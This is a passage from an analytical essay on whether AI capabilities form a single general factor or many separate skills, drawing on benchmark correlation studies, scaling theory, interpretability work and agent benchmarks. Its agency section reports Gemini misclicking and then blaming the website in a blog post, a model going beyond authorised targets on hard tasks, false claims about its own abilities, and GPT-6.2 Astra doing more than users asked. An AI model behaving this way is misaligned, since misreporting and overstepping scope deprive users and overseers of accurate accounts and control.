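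(2 × 0.3) / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55

Mutualism partly supports the skill-by-skill view. Under mutualism, skills are separate and none controls the others, but improving one also improves others, so adding a single skill could have broad effects.

In 2016 Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway revised Thomson's idea in their process overlap theory. They think each test draws on specialised processes, such as picturing an object from another angle, and on general executive ones, such as keeping attention on the task. In their theory, tests in different fields correlate mainly because they need the same executive processes. Weak executive processes can also limit performance on a whole test, since someone who keeps losing track of the question can't make up for it with a large vocabulary.

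An AI equivalent might be remembering instructions throughout a long task. If a weakness in this ability held down most of a model's scores, fixing it would raise most of them, as adding Yudkowsky's missing gear would. Under process overlap, there is no single general ability, but one small improvement could still matter a great deal.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes the disagreement using two meanings of *g*. Psychometric *g* is the statistical pattern, and psychological *g* is a single capacity that would explain it. Supporters of sampling, mutualism and process overlap accept the pattern, at least in a limited form, but deny that the capacity exists.

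### General factors in language models' scores

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), an early large study, examined 591 language models on 12 tests. Scores on the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, more than the 40–50% Ilić and Gignac give for people. They suggest that this is partly because mood and health affect human scores. They also concluded that the tests measured achievement rather than intelligence, meaning that the models did well mostly on what they had learned and showed little sign of reasoning well about new problems.

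Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. Tests in the same category, such as two maths benchmarks, correlated at 0.79, and tests in different categories at 0.68. This small gap fits poorly with a simple version of Thomson's theory, in which two maths tests should share many more skills with each other than with a coding test.

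More recent models show the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

In one study, ten recent models took some tests that psychologists use on people. Their combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one of the tests, a picture version of Raven's matrices in which the model completes a grid of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. Ten models are too few to support a strong conclusion, but the result shows how a general factor depends on which tests researchers include.

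In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed a leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. It listed 421 model configurations that met his criteria, some of them the same model with different settings, and 96 of these had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The benchmarks ranged from graduate science and physics research to banking tasks and professional work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance.

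That is very close to the 81% in the example where each test uses 79 of 100 independent skills. But the match doesn't support Thomson over Spearman, because the first component's share of the variance is calculated only from the correlations, whatever causes them. If all twelve tests depended on one ability with loadings of 0.89, they would also correlate at 0.79, and the first component would account for the same 81% of the variance.

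### Size, release dates and shared improvement

A general factor in AI scores might reflect how developers make models, including how large they make them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that involved looking up attributes in a list, but only 0.11 between judging sports sentences and solving a puzzle about liars.

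One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and scores on it rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. When Kearns removed the part of each test score that parameter count predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48. This is still substantial, so parameter count does not fully explain the correlation.

Kearns also tried a model that includes size and adjusts for lucky guesses and for scores approaching the maximum. The dominant factor then split into two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the common variance, and a smaller one with 14%. He concluded that a general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. But the split was almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when he kept those adjustments and left size out, so much of the apparent dominance came from how he scaled the scores.

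Developers often don't publish the number of parameters in recent models, so Zhu used release dates instead. He fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time, kept only how far each model was above or below the line, and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In both cases, newer models being better overall explains some of the factor, but much of it remains.

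Adjusting for release date also removes real progress, as Zhu acknowledges. Newer models may be better at everything because a single ability has improved, or because developers have improved hundreds of abilities in the same years.

It takes surprisingly little shared progress to produce a strong factor. Suppose each test measures 40 skills and no two tests have any skills in common. Suppose also that newer models tend to be slightly better at everything, so that any two skills correlate at 0.1. The correlation between two tests is then:

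(40 × 0.1) / (1 + 39 × 0.1) = 0.82

Adding up 40 skills averages out most of what is specific to each and leaves the weak trend they share. Two tests can therefore rank models almost identically even though the skills behind them are only weakly related. This also makes high correlations between tests easier to explain on Thomson's account, because the tests no longer need to share 79% of their skills.

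### Signs of a second dimension

If there were only one ability, we would expect the differences left after accounting for it to be noise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a small pattern in those differences. Among benchmarks created since 2023, the first component explained about half the variance. The second was on the borderline of what random data could produce. It had positive weights for tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weights for understanding video and solving extremely hard maths problems.

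The models at one end of this dimension were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and those at the other end were OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI counts this as only slight evidence that developers have to work on abilities separately.

To look for further dimensions, Zhu predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or agent work from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average. But the advantage reversed with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

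These results seem to conflict with Zhu's other finding, that a standard statistical rule justified keeping only one factor. He explains that the rule requires a second factor to be larger than chance would produce among 96 configurations, whereas a small improvement in prediction can be reliable even if the second factor fails that test. A dominant factor can therefore coexist with several smaller abilities.

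Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school-level arithmetic, competition maths and coding, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four from the period after that. He attributes the fall to developers specialising, with some models reasoning at length before answering and others relying on tools.

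Four models are far too few to show this. Their scores can't produce more than three components, so the first would take at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second dimension, and he found no significant second factor in any of the groups he could test. The comparison between the first two groups is better. On five benchmarks, the share falls from 92% to 77%, but each group then has only seven models. Some of the decline could also come from benchmarks becoming too easy. When nearly every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are mostly noise and correlate weakly.

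He also reports that, after he removed the general factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a trade-off in which models gain some skills at the expense of others, but removing the factor makes a negative average almost inevitable. When five tests count about equally towards a factor, each model's five remainders add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on another. The average correlation then has to be about −0.25.

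The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative. Competition maths and graduate-level science correlated at 0.59, and arithmetic and coding at 0.53. This suggests two clusters of related skills, although the link between maths and science weakened considerably from one group of models to the next.

### Why the scores alone cannot decide

Epoch AI distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all developers can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that take entirely separate work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

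A general factor can appear even when the skills being measured don't improve one another. Rich schools tend to have better orchestras, swimming teams and physics results than poor ones, so scoring schools on all three would produce a general factor. It would appear because money pays for each of them separately, not because violin lessons improve swimming.

The table shows three ways that every pair of twelve tests could have a correlation of 0.79, which is about the average Zhu found. In all three, the first component accounts for 81% of the variance.

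| What lies behind the scores | What gives a correlation of 0.79 | What improves if a developer raises one ability or skill |
|---|---|---|
| One common ability | Each test has a loading of 0.89 on it | All twelve scores, by a lot |
| Independent skills that tests share | Each test uses 79 of 100 skills | Most of the scores, by a little |
| Separate skills that improved over the same years | Each test uses 40 skills of its own, and any two skills correlate at 0.086 | One score, by a little |

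The difference that matters for piecemeal accumulation is in the last column, but we can't tell from the correlations which row is correct. They describe how models differ from each other, whereas the dispute is about what would happen to one model if a developer changed something. More data of the same kind would only make the 0.79 more precise.

The scores do rule out the extreme position that each benchmark measures its own ability and none of these abilities correlate, which *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards. Skill-by-skill progress doesn't imply this pattern, and Hanson and Thomson's arguments don't depend on it.

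If we live in the contingent world, progress can still be broad and fast as long as developers have the data, computing power and money to improve every skill. But improving one skill would do little to improve the others, and a fall in investment would slow progress on every benchmark. In the deep world, a cheap improvement to the common ability would raise scores on all of them.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that can't have been in their training data, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. It admits that this is difficult because outsiders don't know what the developers trained on. Kearns says his own data can't support any claim about causes. He suggests changing the parts of the network that seem to produce an ability and seeing which scores change.

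## Separate skills inside a single neural network

Besides studying correlations between benchmarks, researchers can watch a network as it trains and change its internal parts. Developers train an LLM on every subject with one method, predicting the next word, but the network doesn't necessarily become competent in every subject at the same time.

### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

During training, developers track a model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Average loss falls smoothly as models get bigger and train on more text, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both observations. It rests on three assumptions:

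1. Knowledge comes in discrete units, such as a fact or a procedure for continuing a numbered list. A network has either learned a unit or it hasn't.
2. Some units improve more predictions than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
3. Usefulness follows a power law, so a few units help constantly and a very long list of others help rarely.

Suppose also that each prediction depends on just one unit. If we rank the units from most to least useful, the *k*-th helps with this fraction of predictions:

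p_k = C / k^(α+1)

C is a constant that makes the fractions add up to 1, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly usefulness falls. A prediction has loss *b* if the network lacks the unit it needs, and a lower loss *a* if the network has it. After the network has learned *n* units, the loss it could still remove comes from predictions that need a later unit:

remaining loss = (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

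For large *n*, the sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve C / x^(α+1) beyond *n*, which gives:

remaining loss ≈ (b − a) × C / (α n^α)

If α is 1, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so doubling the number of units roughly halves it. Of all the loss the network could remove, 5.8% is left after 10 units, 3.0% after 20 and 1.5% after 40. The 21st unit removes only 0.14% of the total, so the average loss curve looks smooth even though that unit takes the network from failure to success on every prediction that needs it.

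If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, a network twice as large can hold twice as many units. But if a network needs the same number of examples to learn each unit, and α is 1, it needs four times as much text to learn twice as many units, because the rarest unit in the larger set appears a quarter as often as the rarest in the smaller set.

An α of 1 makes the arithmetic easy, but real language models improve much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for network size. At that rate, doubling the units removes less than 6% of the remaining loss, and halving that loss takes about 4,200 times as many units.

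### From puzzles to real text

They first tested the idea on an artificial puzzle with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to tell whether three particular positions in a string of 100 random bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped steeply, at different times for different subtasks, and the average loss followed a smooth power law. The mechanism can therefore work, at least in a puzzle designed to have separate skills.

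The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tested several Pythia LLMs with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting these tokens depends on several units. But we can describe any smooth improvement as many tiny jumps, much as Thomson's defenders can attribute almost any correlation to overlapping skills. The researchers said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and accepted that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

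They also searched for the units directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank roughly as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with a predicted 1.08, but the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2. Noisy artificial data also gave similar curves, so the agreement only mildly supports the prediction.

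In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss by groups of similar examples and found more of these hidden jumps. Breakthroughs in arithmetic and English happened frequently during training, but the average loss concealed them. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model accurately predicts how loss falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

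One reason may be that the 2023 model treats units as independent, when learning one can make another much easier. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) give the example of a network that computes x^8 by learning to square a number and doing so three times, which is probably much easier than learning the eighth power directly. In their version of the model, a network next learns the unit with the highest ratio of usefulness to difficulty, given what it already knows. They trained a small transformer to write numbers in English words and recovered 13 candidate units from the record of its training. In a finer breakdown of the same record, later units tended to be less often useful, as the theory predicts. They haven't tried the method on ordinary text or on an LLM, and they say that complex skills may develop gradually.

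Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied LLMs with up to 13 billion parameters. They tested each model on 91 small tasks, such as changing "run" to "running" or naming a country's capital, about every 20 billion tokens of training. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, and multi-step arithmetic late. The order was similar across models from different developers, with an average correlation of 0.81. This supports the idea that models learn skills in a predictable order, which would make new abilities easier to foresee. But that result counted a task as learned when a model reached a fixed accuracy. The agreement was much weaker when the threshold was a share of each model's own best score.

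### Learning to combine skills

A thousand basic skills make about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion sets of four, so a network can't learn every combination separately. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) gave an early explanation of how it might learn combinations anyway. They used a simple statistical framework, without modelling the training process, to connect a model's loss with its competence at basic skills. They showed that, given the way loss falls with scale, competence at combinations should improve at nearly the same rate as competence at the basic skills. They called this slingshot generalization, because a model seems to gain more ability than its training examples should allow. If they were right, the skill-by-skill view would describe only how models learn basic skills, and most of a model's breadth would come with those skills,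 with little extra training.

The theory didn't specify what combining skills involves, so others tried to test and extend it. *Skill-Mix* (2023) introduced a test of whether a model can use several randomly chosen skills together. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) treats skills as points in a network with random links, where a model can combine two skills directly if they are linked and it has learned both, along with their prerequisites.

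Random networks of this kind change abruptly as links are added. A large number of skills with an average of half a link each form only tiny clusters, but with an average of two links each, about 80% of them belong to one cluster. Separately learned skills could therefore become widely combinable quite suddenly, as people who expect an integration threshold believe. However, this assumes that skills in LLMs are linked randomly, which no one has measured.

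Experiments suggest that neural networks usually don't learn a combined skill before they learn its parts. Some of Liu and colleagues' tasks combined two simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in three before both, perhaps because the network had learned another way to do it.

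They also tried to predict a model's accuracy on a combined task throughout training from tasks that the model represented similarly internally. The average error was about 11 percentage points when they used all the other tasks, and 24 when they used only the simple ones. Combined tasks apparently have something in common that their parts lack, which could be a separate skill of combining.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found a task that networks could hardly learn without also learning its parts. In each of four small puzzles, a network had to tell whether a different group of four bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. A fifth puzzle was the same but for all 16 bits, so it could be solved by combining the answers to the other four. Of 40 networks trained on all five puzzles, 27 learned the fifth, while none of the 40 trained on the fifth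 alone learned it within the same limit of two billion examples.

This may help explain why general models beat specialised ones at many narrow jobs, which Drexler didn't expect. But the puzzle is contrived, and not every narrow skill needs broad training. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, don't have to train them on the whole internet first.

### Machinery that many tasks share

In the same 2025 study, Michaud and colleagues often couldn't cleanly cut one skill out of a network and leave the others intact, as they could if each skill had its own part. They trained networks on two families of puzzles and tried to delete the ability to solve one family, but the networks often kept some of that ability. They also shrank an LLM by removing components, to specialise it in predicting Python code. After some retraining, removing random components worked about as well as removing those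 that seemed least important for Python.

However, a network can spread two separate procedures over the same components, so this overlap doesn't make them a single ability. After Michaud and colleagues trained a puzzle network further with a penalty for using many components, they could delete one family and keep the other.

Studies of circuits, the sets of components that carry out particular tasks, provide better evidence of sharing. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared two tasks in a version of GPT-2. One was completing sentences such as "After Ana met Tom, Tom gave the key to", where the answer is Ana. The other was giving the colour of one object from a list. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads, the components that move information between words. This overlap is less surprising than it looks, because both tasks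 involve picking one item and ruling out others.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from such studies that reuse can occur but shouldn't be assumed for other tasks. In its own experiments, attention heads selected using a symbolic version of a task also had some effect on a version in ordinary English. Both versions required a yes or no answer, so they may have shared only the answering step.

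A network can also find shared structure late in training, an effect researchers call grokking. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on problems like clock arithmetic, where 10 plus 5 is 3. The networks first memorised their training examples and failed on new ones, but much later they got nearly all the new ones right. Neel Nanda and colleagues then analysed a network that had done this. They found that it had gradually built up a general rule before its scores on new examples jumped, and that this rule had replaced its memorised answers. This is a small version of the unification that Hanson's opponents expect, but the rule covers only one kind of sum.

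*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) examines sharing across very different tasks in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. At each token, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and Gurnee and colleagues found patterns in it that correspond to words the model is disposed to output. About 25 of these patterns are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the state. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the "global workspace" that, according to one theory, specialised processes in the brain use to share information.

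In one experiment, researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for France with the one for China, and the model changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so several abilities were using the same pattern. In 192 trials over 16 kinds of question, such replacements produced the expected answer 76 times, and 101 times when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. The replacements worked well for countries and badly for numbers.

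Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten most active patterns at each token. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. Routine skills therefore seem able to run without the workspace that more flexible skills depend on.

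The workspace resembles the general executive processes in Kovacs and Conway's theory of human test scores, because weakness in either one limits many abilities. But suppressing the workspace shows only that those abilities need it, not that strengthening it would improve them. The workspace also relies on knowledge from elsewhere in the network, because replacing the spider with an ant makes the model answer 6 only if it has learned how many legs ants have.

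### One learning method, many skills

A neural network can have a simple learning algorithm and still learn many separate skills. The basic rule for training an LLM is to repeatedly adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Programmers can write this rule in a few lines, but the resulting network may contain more separate skills than anyone could list. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky stressed architecture and Hanson stressed accumulated content, and on this account both matter.

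Michaud and colleagues compared their 2023 model to Minsky's *Society of Mind*, and the model supports much of what Minsky and Hanson believed about the contents of a mind. It also suggests that scaling is more piecemeal than it seems, because in the model, doubling a network's size leaves its existing units as they were and adds rarer ones. If units depend on one another, as in Minniti and colleagues' version, a single new unit can also make others easier to learn.

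The model gives less support to the skill-by-skill view when we consider better learning methods. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the model to explain that a bigger network needs more unique text because rereading the same text doesn't supply examples of new rare skills. The number of examples a unit requires therefore measures learning ability, which a better method could improve, but the model treats that number as fixed.

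Suppose a new method reduced that number by a factor of 100 for every unit. If α is 1 and the network is large enough, it would then learn ten times as many units from the same text. Its knowledge would still be in separate pieces, but one change would account for nine tenths of them, as people looking for a unifying ingredient expect.

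## The uneven skill profiles of AI agents

A network that first learns whatever most often helps it predict text may not do well at tasks people find easy. In 2024 several leading models got about half the questions right on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Helen Toner's 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* uses these results to introduce uneven skill profiles, which many people call jaggedness. The bundle view of agency needs evidence of similar unevenness in agents.

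### The parts of agency

Several parts of agency now have their own tests. The table compares two OpenAI models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. Most of the scores come from OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's planning score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, because ARC Prize, which runs that benchmark, tested both models with the same harness.

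| Part of agency | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | ARC-AGI-3, puzzle games without instructions | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Using tools | AutomationBench, office work with software tools | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Remembering during a task | MRCR, finding one of eight similar passages in up to a million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |
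| Repairing errors | Terminal-Bench 4.0, jobs at a command line | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Knowing its own limits | False claims about its abilities (lower is better) | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Judging when to stop | Going beyond authorised targets on very hard or impossible tasks (lower is better) | 48.2% | 0.0% |

Every score improved, which would happen whether Astra gained one ability or many. OpenAI ran most of the tests and designed the last two.

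None of these tests isolates the skill of keeping to a goal. OpenAI says earlier models sometimes mistook a user's message in the middle of a task for a new goal and lost track of the original request. It says Astra is better at keeping to the original request, but gives no score. The nearest measure is the 50% time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) estimated it at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate is roughly three times that of the best models in mid-2025. An agent can fail a long task because it lacks any one of the skills involved, so the time horizon measures those skills together better than it measures persistence.

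Terminal-Bench also indirectly tests whether an agent can repair errors, since an agent at a command line usually has to read error messages and try again. But an agent can also fail for other reasons. Toner gives a clearer example of an agent without this skill. In AI Village, an online experiment in which models pursue goals such as selling T-shirts, Google's Gemini kept misclicking and then wrote a blog post blaming bugs in the website. In 2026, when ARC Prize let Astra write code while it played a maze game, Astra wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened.

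The best sign that an AI can be strong in one of these skills and weak in another came in November 2026 from Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants, and often does more than the user asked. He had thought models no longer had this problem. His assessment is based on users' reactions and his own judgement rather than a controlled test, but OpenAI's chief executive also admitted that the company had more work to do to make the models nice to work with.

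### Ahead on one test, behind on another

The ranking of the leading models changes from test to test. In OpenAI's table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beats Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when both can use tools. But Astra beats Fable 5.1 by 41.4% to 31.4% on AutomationBench, and by 64.6% to 52.6% on scientific work at a command line.

Two agents can score about the same on one test and far apart on another test of similar work. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, close to Astra's 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scores 19.1%, about a third of Astra's 57.9%.

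Newer models show the same pattern. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score on one widely used index of nine tests, but came first on only four of them and trailed at least three rivals on knowledge work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 valuable fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

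These reversals are compatible with the strong general factor in benchmark scores, which leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

### What a second harness added on ARC-AGI-3

A model's skill profile also depends on the harness. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

Each ARC-AGI-3 task is a small turn-based game with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan a route to it. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with the number a person uses. The test therefore measures something close to learning ability, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires.

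OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the standard harness lowered its models' scores. The model reasoned privately about the game before each move, but the harness then discarded that reasoning and kept only the record of moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted its oldest part.

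OpenAI changed both settings so that its harness kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and had the model summarise the record when it grew too long, a process called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. ARC Prize's second harness, the Provider Adapter, also has these two features.

The adapter affected Astra's score far more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including none. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. It did better there with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because a model that doesn't reason privately has no such reasoning to lose between moves.

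ARC Prize still regards the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI wants tests to match how customers use its models. Both positions are reasonable, but comparing scores from different setups is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it.

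The adapter is closer to Hanson's exception, in which removing a handicap improves many abilities together, than to Yudkowsky's missing gear. It resembles the missing gear in that one small part made nearly all the other skills effective. But the same features raised Sol to only 38.3%, so they weren't enough without a better model, and they were already standard in OpenAI's products.

### Measuring a whole profile

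Choosing a few striking tests can make any system look uneven, so several groups have tried to measure profiles systematically.

*A Definition of AGI* borrows a theory of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. It gives ten abilities 10 points each. These are the scores behind its totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
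| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained, while three abilities didn't improve at all. This is some evidence that abilities advance separately, although it comes from only two models. Weighting the abilities equally hides how much a single gap can matter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency, and a system that remembers nothing new could in principle score 90%.

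In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) score what each question requires. They wrote 18 scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover features such as length that make a question harder without requiring more ability. An LLM rated 16,108 questions on each scale. If a model's levels on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question requires (0, 4, 1, 0), the model will probably fail, because it has level 2 on the second scale and the question requires level 4.

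The method predicts success fairly well. Given one question that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, both from tasks the method hasn't seen, it rates the first as more likely to succeed about 85% of the time. Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while reasoning, learning and understanding other minds were better in models that reason at length. Different changes to a model therefore seem to improve different skills, though one change can improve several together.

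The ADeLe Team, which developed these scales, thinks it is inconsistent to say that LLMs have only one to three underlying abilities and also that their abilities are jagged. Both claims can be true, because a factor describes how models differ from one another, whereas jaggedness describes how they differ from people. If all models had the same uneven profile, its shape wouldn't vary between them, so no factor would reflect it. The team itself notes that factor analysis can't find an ability that all models share or all lack. It would miss long-term memory storage, for example, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

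Another approach puts people and models on the same scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, and a 2026 extension divides it into four: fluid intelligence (solving abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Human groups, from average adults to committees of experts, count as extra test-takers. The expected score on a benchmark is:

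score = c + (1 − c) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The θs are the test-taker's four skill levels, the *a*s measure how much the benchmark depends on each skill, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, *c* is the score from guessing, and S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. By this measure, models had passed every human group on science by September 2026. They ranked between average adults and experts on abstract puzzles, and about level with skilled generalists on agentic work.

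These results are tentative. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the researchers had to make assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, though models still ranked below the average adult on puzzles. The formula also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. The researchers tried a version in which a task needs all its skills at once, which may suit agents better, but the calculation did not converge.

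METR measures a model's time horizon by how long the tasks it can complete take people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measure beyond software and research tasks. In a preliminary version, models' horizons were similar for software, maths contests and understanding video, but about 100 times shorter for operating a computer. *Where's my ten minute AGI* (2025) gives consistent figures for OSWorld's simple computer tasks, which took people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeeded about 73% of the time and the best systems a little over 40%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

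### Why the unevenness might last

Toner gives four reasons to expect jaggedness to continue. The most important is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check success. Tests can check a program automatically, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of coding problems. A business strategy may take years to show results, and by then it's hard to tell what caused them.

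Toner's next reason is that some jobs depend on information nobody has written down. A codebase is text that a model can read, but one of her colleagues manages grants through a set of awkward university portals, some with outdated instructions, and has to know whom to phone for an exception. The other two reasons are that some agents face people trying to trick them, and that some work is physical. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds they don't quite work and makes new ones.

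Cost may add to the unevenness. Kan and colleagues expect AI's impact to become even more concentrated in a few fields, because the best models are already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate for this reason. If developers choose what to work on in the same way, they will put the most work into skills that are already strong.

Toner's argument is about the order in which AI gains skills. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, and that it could be very disruptive while its skills are still uneven.

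The reply is that the weak spots keep improving. Operating a computer, the worst of METR's fields in 2025, is the obvious example. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1. The benchmark has changed since 2025, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 40%, but the improvement is clearly large. ARC Prize had also expected people to keep their advantage in learning new games with few actions, but with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

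Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index of how uneven a model's skills are. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, capped at, say, 3 in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of these numbers. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a maths contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 and 0.47 above average on the same tasks, so its index was 0.91.

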